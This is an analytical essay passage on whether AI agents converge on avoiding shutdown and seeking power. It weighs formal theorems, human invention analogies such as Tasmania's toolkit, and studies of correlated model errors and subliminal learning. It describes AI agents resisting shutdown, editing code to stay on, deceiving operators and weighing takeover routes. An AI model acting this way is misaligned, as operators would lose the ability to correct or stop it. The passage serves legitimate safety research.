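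### From avoiding shutdown to seizing power

Thorstad accepts the theorems of Turner and colleagues as mathematics but denies that they support a prediction of catastrophe. One of his objections is that they address the wrong premise. They suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think agents will pursue goals whose achievement would permanently disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance matters only later in that argument, to explain why people couldn't stop such an agent. An agent could also seek power, meaning a greater ability to achieve its goals, in order to save whales.

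This objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that the desire for power can be limited. A state that seeks power, for example, need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people in them. But the premise that agents with different goals face common practical problems is much weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, and a tendency to avoid shutdown would be enough to support it.

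Thorstad's example of Dreamland is a more serious problem for the modest claim. Suppose that instead of switching the agent off, its operators offer it a large network of harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. Once the agent enters, it can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions will favour entering. If nine such states replace the single off state and the agent has the same three options outside, it enters with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Operators could then apparently solve the shutdown problem by offering agents a large enough network of harmless states.

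A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If nine kinds of sheep can count as one outcome, we need a reason to count paperclips, diamonds and maps as three separate outcomes.

There may be such a reason, though it comes from the agent's goals. An agent that wants something in the outside world gets no more of it by counting one kind of sheep than another, whereas making paperclips has very different effects from mapping the seabed. People mostly build agents to have effects outside the computer, so it is plausible to assume that an agent has goals of this kind. But the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to require so few assumptions about what agents want.

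Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged versions of an agent's values don't motivate it. If an agent values being off at 3 and the other outcomes at 2, 1 and 0, it will accept shutdown, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements of those numbers would have made it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had those values. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady in the street when he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but it wasn't just luck that he turned out otherwise. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one.

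Turner and Tadepalli suggest a partial answer. A useful general-purpose system is one that people can direct to many different tasks, and their theorem requires this flexibility. They also allow the set of settings to be restricted to plausible ones, provided that it still contains the necessary partners. This makes the rearrangements more relevant but not equally probable, because people may still direct the system to some tasks much more often than others.

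### The goals of trained agents

Each of these results, except the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, needs some assumption about how goals are distributed before we can use it to predict how trained agents are likely to behave.

| Result | Assumption about goals | Do trained agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Probably not, since designers aim for particular goals |
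| Turner and Tadepalli | Every permitted setting counts equally | Only if training makes the settings about equally likely |
| Tarsney | Rearrangements are equally likely and no goal is ruled out | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Gallow | Outcomes have the same expected value, and their values are independent | Probably not, since similar outcomes tend to have similar values |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The agent cares little about a region and adds up values across regions | Possibly, for some agents and regions |

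None of these papers measures how the final goals of trained agents are distributed, so the last column is a judgement. Training can produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but which came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yet this mistake was closely related to the intended task. If training had rearranged its values at random, the agent might just as easily have come to avoid keys.

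Trained agents might not pursue the reward they received in training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained agents only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

Departures from randomness can make convergence either weaker or stronger. Let q be the share of agents that value being off most because their designers built them that way, and let the rest have random goals. With n other outcomes, the probability that staying on is best becomes:

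P = (1 − q) × n / (n + 1)

Designers can lower this probability by raising q. But if they give every agent a task that it values more than anything else and can finish only while it is on, the probability is 1, however few tasks there are. Commercial agents may often be closer to this case than to agents with random goals, because customers want work done. If so, we can expect a common problem because the tasks people assign usually take time, without assuming that the agents' goals are random.

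Tarsney's case in which one position offers everything the other does and more is the part of the mathematics that depends least on the spread of goals. If staying on has no drawbacks and the agent can still switch itself off later, staying on is at least as good as switching off now for every possible goal about final outcomes. The spread of goals matters only for working out how many agents would gain by staying on. But staying on is rarely without drawbacks when an operator has asked the agent to stop. The agent may have to deceive someone or lose the operator's trust, and if it cares about either, it has a reason to let the operator switch it off.

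## Why a useful strategy may not be found or pursued

Most of the power theorems assume an agent that already knows which option is best. A real agent has to discover a way of staying switched on or gathering resources, and then judge that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Capable people have often gone without tools that look useful to us, so we can't assume that an agent will do either.

Before European contact, nobody in the Americas seems to have used wheels for transport. People in Mexico, at least, knew of the wheel, since potters there made small clay animals that rolled on axles. But Mexico had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and porters could climb paths that carts could not. This explains the lack of ox carts better than the lack of handcarts, which need no animal and would have been useful on level ground. Perhaps nobody thought of building a handcart, or somebody did and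 found that it wasn't worth the trouble.

### The Tasmanian toolkit

Tasmanians may have lost tools that their ancestors had. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

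At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, there were no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear from the island's sites, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. One archaeologist suspects that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich thinks never having fished would be just as puzzling, because other peoples on cool coasts depended on fish.

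Henrich's explanation is that the island had too few people to keep up difficult skills. In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person available. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners surpass it through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how widely the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Average skill rises only if N is greater than:

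N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill. That is enough for a skill to improve if α is seven times β, which requires about 616 learners, but the skill will decline if α is eight times β, which requires about 1,674. A small difference in difficulty can thus determine whether a skill survives, which would explain how Tasmanians could improve their stone tools while losing other tools. But Henrich had no measurements of α and β for real tools, and hoped that experiments would supply them.

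Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up these things because they had better options, such as hunting seals instead of fishing. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and also hunted seals. The Fuegians fished, wore sewn capes and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate a poor explanation for the Tasmanian toolkit, but two societies aren't enough to show that population was the cause.

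*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that bone points are the only artefacts we know Tasmanians stopped making. People could easily make these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all more difficult. If they lost only an easy skill, a shortage of experts probably wasn't the reason. The two sides disagree even about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude.

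The model also depends on how people learn. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich shows that some learning from parents would slow the change without altering the threshold, but Vaesen and colleagues found that population size makes no difference if people learn only from a parent. They also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and only two found that population mattered.

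The anthropologist Dwight Read was an early critic of Henrich's explanation. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, point out that even a group of 500 should have about ten people in the top 2 per cent for any skill. They think a toolkit is limited by whether a more complex tool is worth the effort of making and carrying it. Among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of tools is related to how often people move and how uncertain their food supply is. The best of 5,000 people will usually be better than the best of 500, which weakens the point about the ten experts. But this advantage grows slowly with group size, and the evidence on food and mobility doesn't depend on the point about experts.

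Even access to more experts doesn't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes in which each participant could learn from one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when people had a single predecessor, possibly because those with more had too much to remember.

The critics have the stronger case about Tasmania, mainly because the list of definite losses is so short. But either explanation is a problem for the premise. People can lack a useful tool because they can't sustain the skill, on Henrich's account, or because the tool takes too much effort, on Read's.

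### Tools that no individual could invent

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that even the simplest societies depend on tools too hard for any individual to invent. The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, for example, needed tailored caribou clothing, snow houses, kayaks, multi-part harpoons, and soapstone lamps that burned seal fat because there was no wood. In the 1840s, John Franklin's expedition spent two winters trapped in the ice in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries, and every man eventually died. The explorers were as intelligent as the Inuit and had every reason to learn, but they lacked the local knowledge. Ignorance may not fully explain their deaths, though, because they were also a large party in a place that supported only small groups.

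Even experts usually improve tools in small steps. North American blacksmiths took about a century to develop an axe head with a heavy, flat back, which made the axe easier to swing and useful as a hammer. European shipbuilders took more than 500 years to develop the modern rudder. Builders in the Baltic hung a rudder from the stern, probably borrowing the idea of iron hinges from the doors of castles and cathedrals. It steered badly at first because the water behind the ships of the time was turbulent. Shipbuilders spent centuries changing the masts and the shape of the stern to suit it.

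Boyd and colleagues conclude that "people don't invent complex tools, populations do". This is compatible with independent invention, since they note that rudders in China and the Indian Ocean seem to have developed separately from European ones. It also fits the experiment in which volunteers worked out stone flaking by themselves, because flaking takes few steps and a sharp flake is useful at once. But it limits the idea of a forced move, because hardly anyone could invent a bow from scratch, even though most people can see that a spear should be thrown point first.

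Invention seems to require suitable materials, the ability to search for solutions, enough time, and a path whose intermediate steps are also useful. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, explains why the path matters. Chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the ends of branches. Even if they got better at biting, the spears would never get very sharp, because biting crushes and dampens the fibres. To make better spears, they would need something new, such as a stone edge and later fire to harden the wood.

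People can also know about a useful effect long before they can use it. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but they couldn't do much with static electricity without many other discoveries. The Mexican figurines may be a similar case. Their makers knew that wheels roll, but a full-sized cart also needs strong axles, a decent road and something to pull it.

### What an AI agent would need

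These conditions have rough counterparts for an AI agent that might try to avoid shutdown.

| Condition for invention | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Materials | Actions that can affect whether it stays on |
| Ability to search | Planning, and knowledge of its own situation |
| Time | A goal that extends far enough into the future |
| Useful intermediate steps | Partial progress that it can recognize and build on |

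Carlsmith gives a similar list of conditions for an AI system to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. The system must be able to make plans, and those plans must control what it does. It must understand its situation well enough to see how it could get power and what the power would be useful for. Even then, its search may never reach a plan to get power, just as a person who would profit from a fraud may never think of committing it. The system's goals must also extend far enough into the future for it to use what it gains. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, extra computing power might help, but it may not have time to break into another machine to get it.

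Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because customers want assistants that can run a project for weeks or help a company grow over several years. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. Agents can also vary widely in the actions available to them. A chatbot without access to other programs can ask its operator not to switch it off but can't disable the switch.

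Human societies are a poor guide to how long an AI model would need to find a useful strategy. A society may need generations to improve a tool because each person has one short life and learns imperfectly from others. A capable model can try many approaches in a single run, so it may find the same improvement much sooner. It also starts with a large part of what people have written down. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that billions of people produced that knowledge over millennia of observation and testing. A model that has learned from it is more like a newcomer to the Arctic who has read everything the Inuit know about living there than like Franklin's crew, who lacked that knowledge.

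AI systems have already proved mathematical conjectures that generations of mathematicians had left open. Heylighen doubts that this ability carries over to societies, markets and other systems where information is unreliable, and thinks that progress there requires people and instruments to collect new data. This distinction is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about shutdown. Taking control of a country's electricity supply would require a great deal of feedback from the world, but an agent that can read and edit the program that will stop it may need only a few steps to stay on. Tasmania and the missing carts are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee invention, but they give little reason to think that a capable model would miss such a simple strategy.

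### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

An agent that has found a useful strategy may still reject it. Thorstad separates three claims: Goal Realization (certain things would help with many goals), Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to pursue those things) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity).

Thorstad's bank-robbery example shows how much these claims differ. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank for money. He also thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it. Money and power are useful to all these people, so their usefulness can't explain why some ways of getting them are acceptable and others are not. That depends on what else people care about.

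Carlsmith's framework makes it possible to compare these considerations. He imagines an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie, and then live in hiding. Let p be her chance of success, a the value of the money to her, f the cost of failing, i her dislike of what she would have to do, and s the value of simply keeping her job. In a simplified form, she steals if:

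p × a − (1 − p) × f − i > s

Suppose a is 10, f is 20, i is 4 and s is 1. With an even chance of success, the left side is −9, so she keeps her job. With a 95 per cent chance, it is 4.5, so she steals, though her preferences haven't changed. But if i is 10, she won't steal even if success is certain. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is like the last case. An agent that behaves well only because it would probably fail is more like the employee when i is 4 and she dislikes stealing less, and its behaviour could change as it becomes more capable.

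The premise that agents find and pursue good solutions requires only Goal Pursuit, and only for modest means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an argument about how much weight an agent gives to different outcomes. Thorstad says that the agent would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or care enough about something else to outweigh it. An agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, in the sense that people wouldn't want it to have that goal, but it would hardly be a threat.

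Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would take instructions as literally as the machines in some well-known thought experiments. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours in order to test cures for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, and it rejected the plan on the grounds that the aim was to save lives. This shows that the model could recognize the moral objection, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would act if heeding the objection kept it from reaching its goal.

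### Agents with many values

Heylighen argues more generally that we should expect restraint because intelligent agents have many values that limit one another. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight. Someone hunting an animal may turn back on hearing a twig crack. He argues that evolution gave organisms this mixture of partly conflicting values because no single measure would work in an unpredictable world. Language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing. He says that such a model, if asked to design a paperclip factory, would have no chance of suggesting human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step.

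He adds that an agent with only one goal would be hopelessly inefficient. If it tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and every human being. It would also have to consider how its solutions might interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but introduces the problem of rust. The number of combinations soon exceeds what any physical computer could examine.

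This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything, but an agent can notice an immediate obstacle without listing every possible one. People can't foresee everything that might go wrong either, yet they save money and lock their doors. Heylighen himself explains how organisms use learned and inherited shortcuts to avoid endless calculation. An AI agent could likewise learn that more computing time usually helps.

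The claim that values restrain one another is harder to answer. The best reply comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People will fight for air when they run out of it, but they don't stockpile oxygen when they have enough. Their desire to improve the world has no such limit, so someone with both desires will always have a use for more resources. The same would be true of an AI system with many goals if at least one of them had no limit, which becomes more likely as the number of goals grows. If each of 20 goals independently has a 5 per cent chance of having no limit, the chance that at least one has no limit is about 64 per cent.

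Even a system whose only goal was as modest as painting one car red could keep spending resources on making sure that the car was red and that nobody would ever repaint it.

However, the same arithmetic applies to restraint. If each of 20 values has a 5 per cent chance of forbidding some harmful way of getting resources, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one forbids it. An agent with many values is therefore more likely both to want more resources and to object to some ways of getting them. An agent with an unlimited desire would always find extra resources useful, which is Goal Realization again. Whether it takes them depends on how strongly its other values weigh against doing so.

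Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on a mixture of values. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. An agent can likewise hold a value and still sacrifice it for other values whenever protecting it is inconvenient. This objection is serious, but it depends on the value being weak, and people who care a little about chimpanzees are poor evidence about how an agent that cares a great deal about humans would act.

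Carlsmith argues that restraint can also fail because an agent that could take over the world easily and by many different routes could probably find one that its values didn't rule out. Suppose each route has a 90 per cent chance of being ruled out, independently of the others. If the agent has 20 routes, the chance that its values rule out all of them is only 12 per cent.

That calculation applies to objections to particular methods, such as lying or stealing. An agent that objects to the result, humans losing control, has the same reason to reject all 20 routes. Even an agent without that objection may have few routes open to it and a good chance of failing on each. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers should try to shape both what agents want and what they can do, much as societies discourage theft by teaching children that it is wrong and by locking doors.

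## Whether AI agents are independent of one another

Suppose agents from ten companies all try to avoid shutdown. If each has worked out that it can't finish its task while it is off, their common problem explains why they act alike. But the companies probably trained them on much of the same text, including stories about machines that won't let anyone turn them off. If the agents are repeating those stories, we can't count them as ten separate cases. This is Galton's problem again, and it is harder to avoid with AI because no two populations of models have developed in isolation, as some human societies separated by oceans did.

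### Three explanations of the same behaviour

When AI agents share a behaviour, the possible explanations resemble those for human universals. Training may have given the agents a disposition towards the behaviour, as evolution gives animals instincts. The agents may instead have copied it, either from one another (diffusion) or from something in their shared past, such as human text or an earlier model (common descent). Or each agent may have worked it out from the problem it faced, as independent invention requires.

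In Yudkowsky's example, air passengers all have tickets but no drive to buy them, so we can't infer a disposition from behaviour alone. We could test for such a drive by offering them tickets to places they have no reason to visit. Similarly, a chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up whenever that improves its chance of checkmate.

An agent that gathers computing time only as a means should stop when more time no longer helps, whereas an agent with a disposition to gather it may keep doing so. This test is worse at detecting copying, because an agent can copy a behaviour along with the reason for it. Someone who learned from a neighbour to carry an umbrella still leaves it at home on a sunny day. To detect copying, researchers have to change what the agent could have copied from.

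| Explanation | If the behaviour stops being useful | If the training or source changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition from training | It may continue | It weakens if training stops rewarding it |
| Copying | It stops only if the agent also learned what it is for | It weakens or disappears without the source |
| Working it out | It stops | It continues if the agent can still reason about the problem |

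The explanations can also combine. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If an agent does better on its tasks when it happens to get more computing time, training makes it more likely to seek computing time in future. Eventually it may do so without reasoning about why computing time is useful. If two companies separately trained agents that developed this habit, the two training processes would have produced the same solution to the same problem. This would still be convergence, even though neither agent had invented anything and each had something like an instinct. It would be more like the evolution of eyes in different animals than the invention of pottery.

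### Seeking power when it serves no purpose

Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that models may come to seek power without needing it for anything else. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, since a habit that was useful in training can persist after it stops being useful. Another is persona selection, in which training brings out one of the many characters that a language model has learned to imitate. A model that plays a power-hungry character may seek power because that character would.

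Taylor is particularly worried about models with uneven abilities. A model might be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. It could succeed at dangerous actions as part of a plan that had no chance of bringing it power. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the risk from rational power-seeking, because a rational agent would wait until it had a plausible chance of success.

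Such a model would behave roughly as the convergence thesis predicts, but for a different reason. Anyone who counted it as instrumental convergence would be mistaking a drive for a means, which is the opposite of the mistake about the passengers.

Turner, whose theorems concern instrumental reasons to seek power, suggests in the post *Intrinsic power-seeking* that trained agents might also prefer power for its own sake. A reader replied that this still sounds instrumental, since an agent might seek too much power because doing so had so often worked. The reader seems right about where the habit comes from. But a habit can outlast its purpose, as when a person keeps hoarding food decades after a famine. If an agent keeps gathering power when power is useless to it, its present behaviour isn't instrumental.

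Imitation and reward can also favor different behavior. According to the post *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, which one has more influence depends on how familiar the situation is from each kind of training and how much each kind has shaped the model overall. The post says imitation has some advantages because it comes first and seems to produce stronger learning. It adds that acting like a helpful character rarely conflicts with doing well on tasks. If that is right, models may resemble one another in everyday conversation mainly because they imitate similar text, and in long technical tasks mainly because developers reward similar results.

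These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish how common such dispositions are. To investigate where the dispositions come from, developers could use the mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They might be able to show that an agent avoids shutdown because training rewarded it for doing so, and not because it reasons its way to that choice each time.

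### Similar answers

Models from different companies often give similar answers even when there is no correct one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 per cent.

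Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a range of phone cases. Two other models wrote exactly the same motto for a web page about success, but both were Qwen models from the same company, so the match is not very surprising. Jiang and colleagues do not settle the causes, but they mention shared sources of data and the possibility that some models trained on text that other models had written.

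Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which were between 10 and 20 per cent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that such pairs mostly answer different questions. They found a median similarity of 70 to 72 per cent between answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. A score of 71 per cent may therefore show little more than that two models were answering the same question.

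Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas were more than 80 per cent similar, whereas the original study's answers to the same question exceeded that level two to three times as often. But the original study's rate comes from repeated answers by single models, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

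Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The models may just reflect human usage, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, or they may be unusually narrow. A sample of human answers would help to settle this. The researchers tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of it.

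Which of them is right hardly matters for the question of independence, because models that produce "river" as often as people do have still learned it from people. Fifteen models trained on the poets' work almost certainly did not arrive at the metaphor independently, though several of the poets may have.

### Similar mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is poor evidence that models share a source, because independent reasoners can reach the same correct answers, just as aliens could arrive at our arithmetic. Shared mistakes are better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of about 14,000. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

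In the larger group of models, this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group it happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of such cases, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. They also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and these models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

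But wrong answers are less arbitrary than the shapes of digits. Test writers try to include tempting mistakes, and students who have never met fall for the same ones. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for shared mistakes, just as answers to unrelated questions were in the study of similarity.

The effect of known relationships between models is better evidence of common descent, because all the models in a group faced the same questions. In the larger group, a shared base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. These effects are fairly small compared with the average agreement of 42 per cent, so most of the agreement must have some other cause.

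The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even between models from different companies with different architectures. More accurate models may have learned more of the same material. But the questions they still get wrong may also be the most misleading ones, and where the answer key is mistaken, the best models will all give the same "wrong" answer. Shared training material and being asked the same questions therefore explain the finding about equally well.

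*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes.

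This correlation also needs a baseline. Suppose that half the outcomes are yes, and that two forecasters choose every forecast at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other or the facts. The correlation between their errors is:

r = Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Their errors are correlated because any forecast is too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Real models don't forecast at random, so a correlation of 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. But the calculation shows that independent forecasters can have highly correlated errors merely because they forecast the same events.

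The pattern of errors across topics is more useful. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, describes the same forecasting study as a companion to his own and reports that the models forecast too high or too low on largely the same topics as people had before ChatGPT existed. We would expect this if the models had inherited human biases from human text, although some topics may mislead any forecaster.

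Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, built a taxonomy of language models from correlations between their wrong answers. Like the tree diagram of knots, this taxonomy can suggest descent but can't establish it.

### Traits that pass between models

In some experiments, researchers know the line of descent because they created it. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, though this training data includes neither the instruction nor any mention of owls.

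Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. A student trained with an instruction calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only about 1 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen.

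Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this explanation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that students with the smallest add-on picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose whole model was trained. But training the whole model also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and other ways of restraining the training strengthened the effect. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be specific to LoRA, though it depends heavily on how developers train the student.

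The effect is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. In one comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, students from two other base models overtook students from the teacher's own base partway through training. All of these bases were versions of Pythia, a family of small models, so even the two other bases were closely related to the teacher's.

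In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to its preference. The remaining answers can still pass the preference to an unrelated model. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in them. If so, the transfer is ordinary copying of traces that the filter missed.

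These experiments show that a trait can spread through data that looks unrelated to it. Two agents could therefore share an inclination because they descend from the same model or because one learned from text the other wrote, and inspecting the text might not reveal this. But a love of owls is much simpler than a strategy for avoiding shutdown, and the experiments don't show that such a strategy would spread as easily.

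Models with the same ancestor can also diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 separate times on the same prompts in the same order, letting the model choose its own reward after each answer. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, some professed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model set its own rewards is unusual. Still, if models from one ancestor can diverge this much, we can't attribute every later similarity between related models to ancestry alone. Something must also have kept the shared trait in place, and it could have been a problem that the models had in common.

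Agents can also copy from one another while they work. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents on separate tasks shared techniques, so their behaviour was alike partly because of diffusion. One of the incident's investigators discusses it in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026).

### Counting the inventions of attention

In a recent study, Spiro lists 14 features of neural networks that he says were each invented independently at least three times by different research groups. He counts five inventions of attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. He also counts five each for normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, and gating, which controls how much information passes from one part to the next.

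Spiro then applies a stricter test, counting inventions separately only if they share no authors and belong to different areas of application. Attention, normalization and gating each drop from five inventions to four. The four for attention come from work on language, images, video, and combinations of different kinds of data.

Even this test is much weaker than the one for pottery, because a researcher who works on images can easily read a paper about language, while the first potters of the Amazon can't have seen a pot from Mali. Spiro acknowledges this and treats his counts as upper bounds. If every later group had learned of attention from the first, the true count would be one. To narrow the range between one and four, somebody would have to find out what each group had read, or show that two groups had the idea before either published it.

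The count also can't show how common reinvention is, because the list includes only features invented at least three times and leaves out any that appeared once and spread. The list also describes features fairly coarsely. Attention for video and attention for text do similar jobs, but an engineer might regard them as different designs.

More importantly, the inventors were human researchers. If they did work separately, the count is evidence that few designs are good at certain tasks and that capable people tend to find them, but it doesn't show whether AI agents arrive at their strategies separately. If anything, the success of attention has made models less independent, because competing companies now build their models around it.

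### How many cases do ten agents provide?

Independence is a matter of degree, so it helps to estimate how much evidence a group of related agents provides. Suppose we want to know how often agents avoid shutdown, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents in whether they do. A standard formula in statistics says that n such agents are worth this many independent ones:

n′ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

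If the correlation between agents, ρ, is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to only about 2. If ρ is 0.1, ten are equivalent to about 5 and a hundred to about 9. The equivalent number of independent agents can't exceed 1/ρ, however many we test. A few agents with really different histories would therefore be more informative than many with similar ones.

The studies of answers and mistakes don't give a value of ρ for shutdown. Models could agree about metaphors but differ in how they treat an off switch, or the reverse. Still, the studies give us good reason not to assume that ρ is zero.

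Human writing is probably the hardest source for agents to avoid. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. This is meant as a criticism of the stories, but models also learn from what people write. A model that resists shutdown may be imitating a human story about machines, whether or not resisting would help with its task.

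Not everything an agent does can come from its training data, though. An agent may have been trained on many stories about machines that avoid shutdown, but not on a program that researchers wrote later for a single test. If it discovers that editing one line of that program would prevent the agent's shutdown, it has worked out that step itself, even if it copied the general idea. Similarly, people who learn about farming from their neighbours may still have to work out how to grow a plant that the neighbours never had.

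Agents are therefore more likely to arrive independently at the details of what they do than at the general idea that staying switched on is useful. This is a problem for the comparison with human inventions, because the convergence thesis is about the general idea.

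## What experiments on AI agents show

We can rarely tell from watching a single agent whether it worked out a strategy or picked it up from human text. But experimenters can change the agent's goal, its situation and even what it learned from, none of which an anthropologist can do with a society.

If agents adopt a strategy because it solves a problem they all face, we should expect four things:

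1. The strategy appears in agents with different final goals.
2. It disappears when researchers remove the problem.
3. Agents drop it when they have a better means.
4. It appears in agents that never learned from human text.

No single result is enough to show that AI agents converge on instrumental goals. Removing the problem that a strategy solves can reveal that an agent is disposed to use the strategy whether or not it helps. But this test can't detect a strategy that the agent copied from people along with the reason for it, so the surest way to rule out such copying is to train agents without human text. If the agents all have the same goal, these experiments also don't show that different goals lead to the same means.

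### Shelters without human examples

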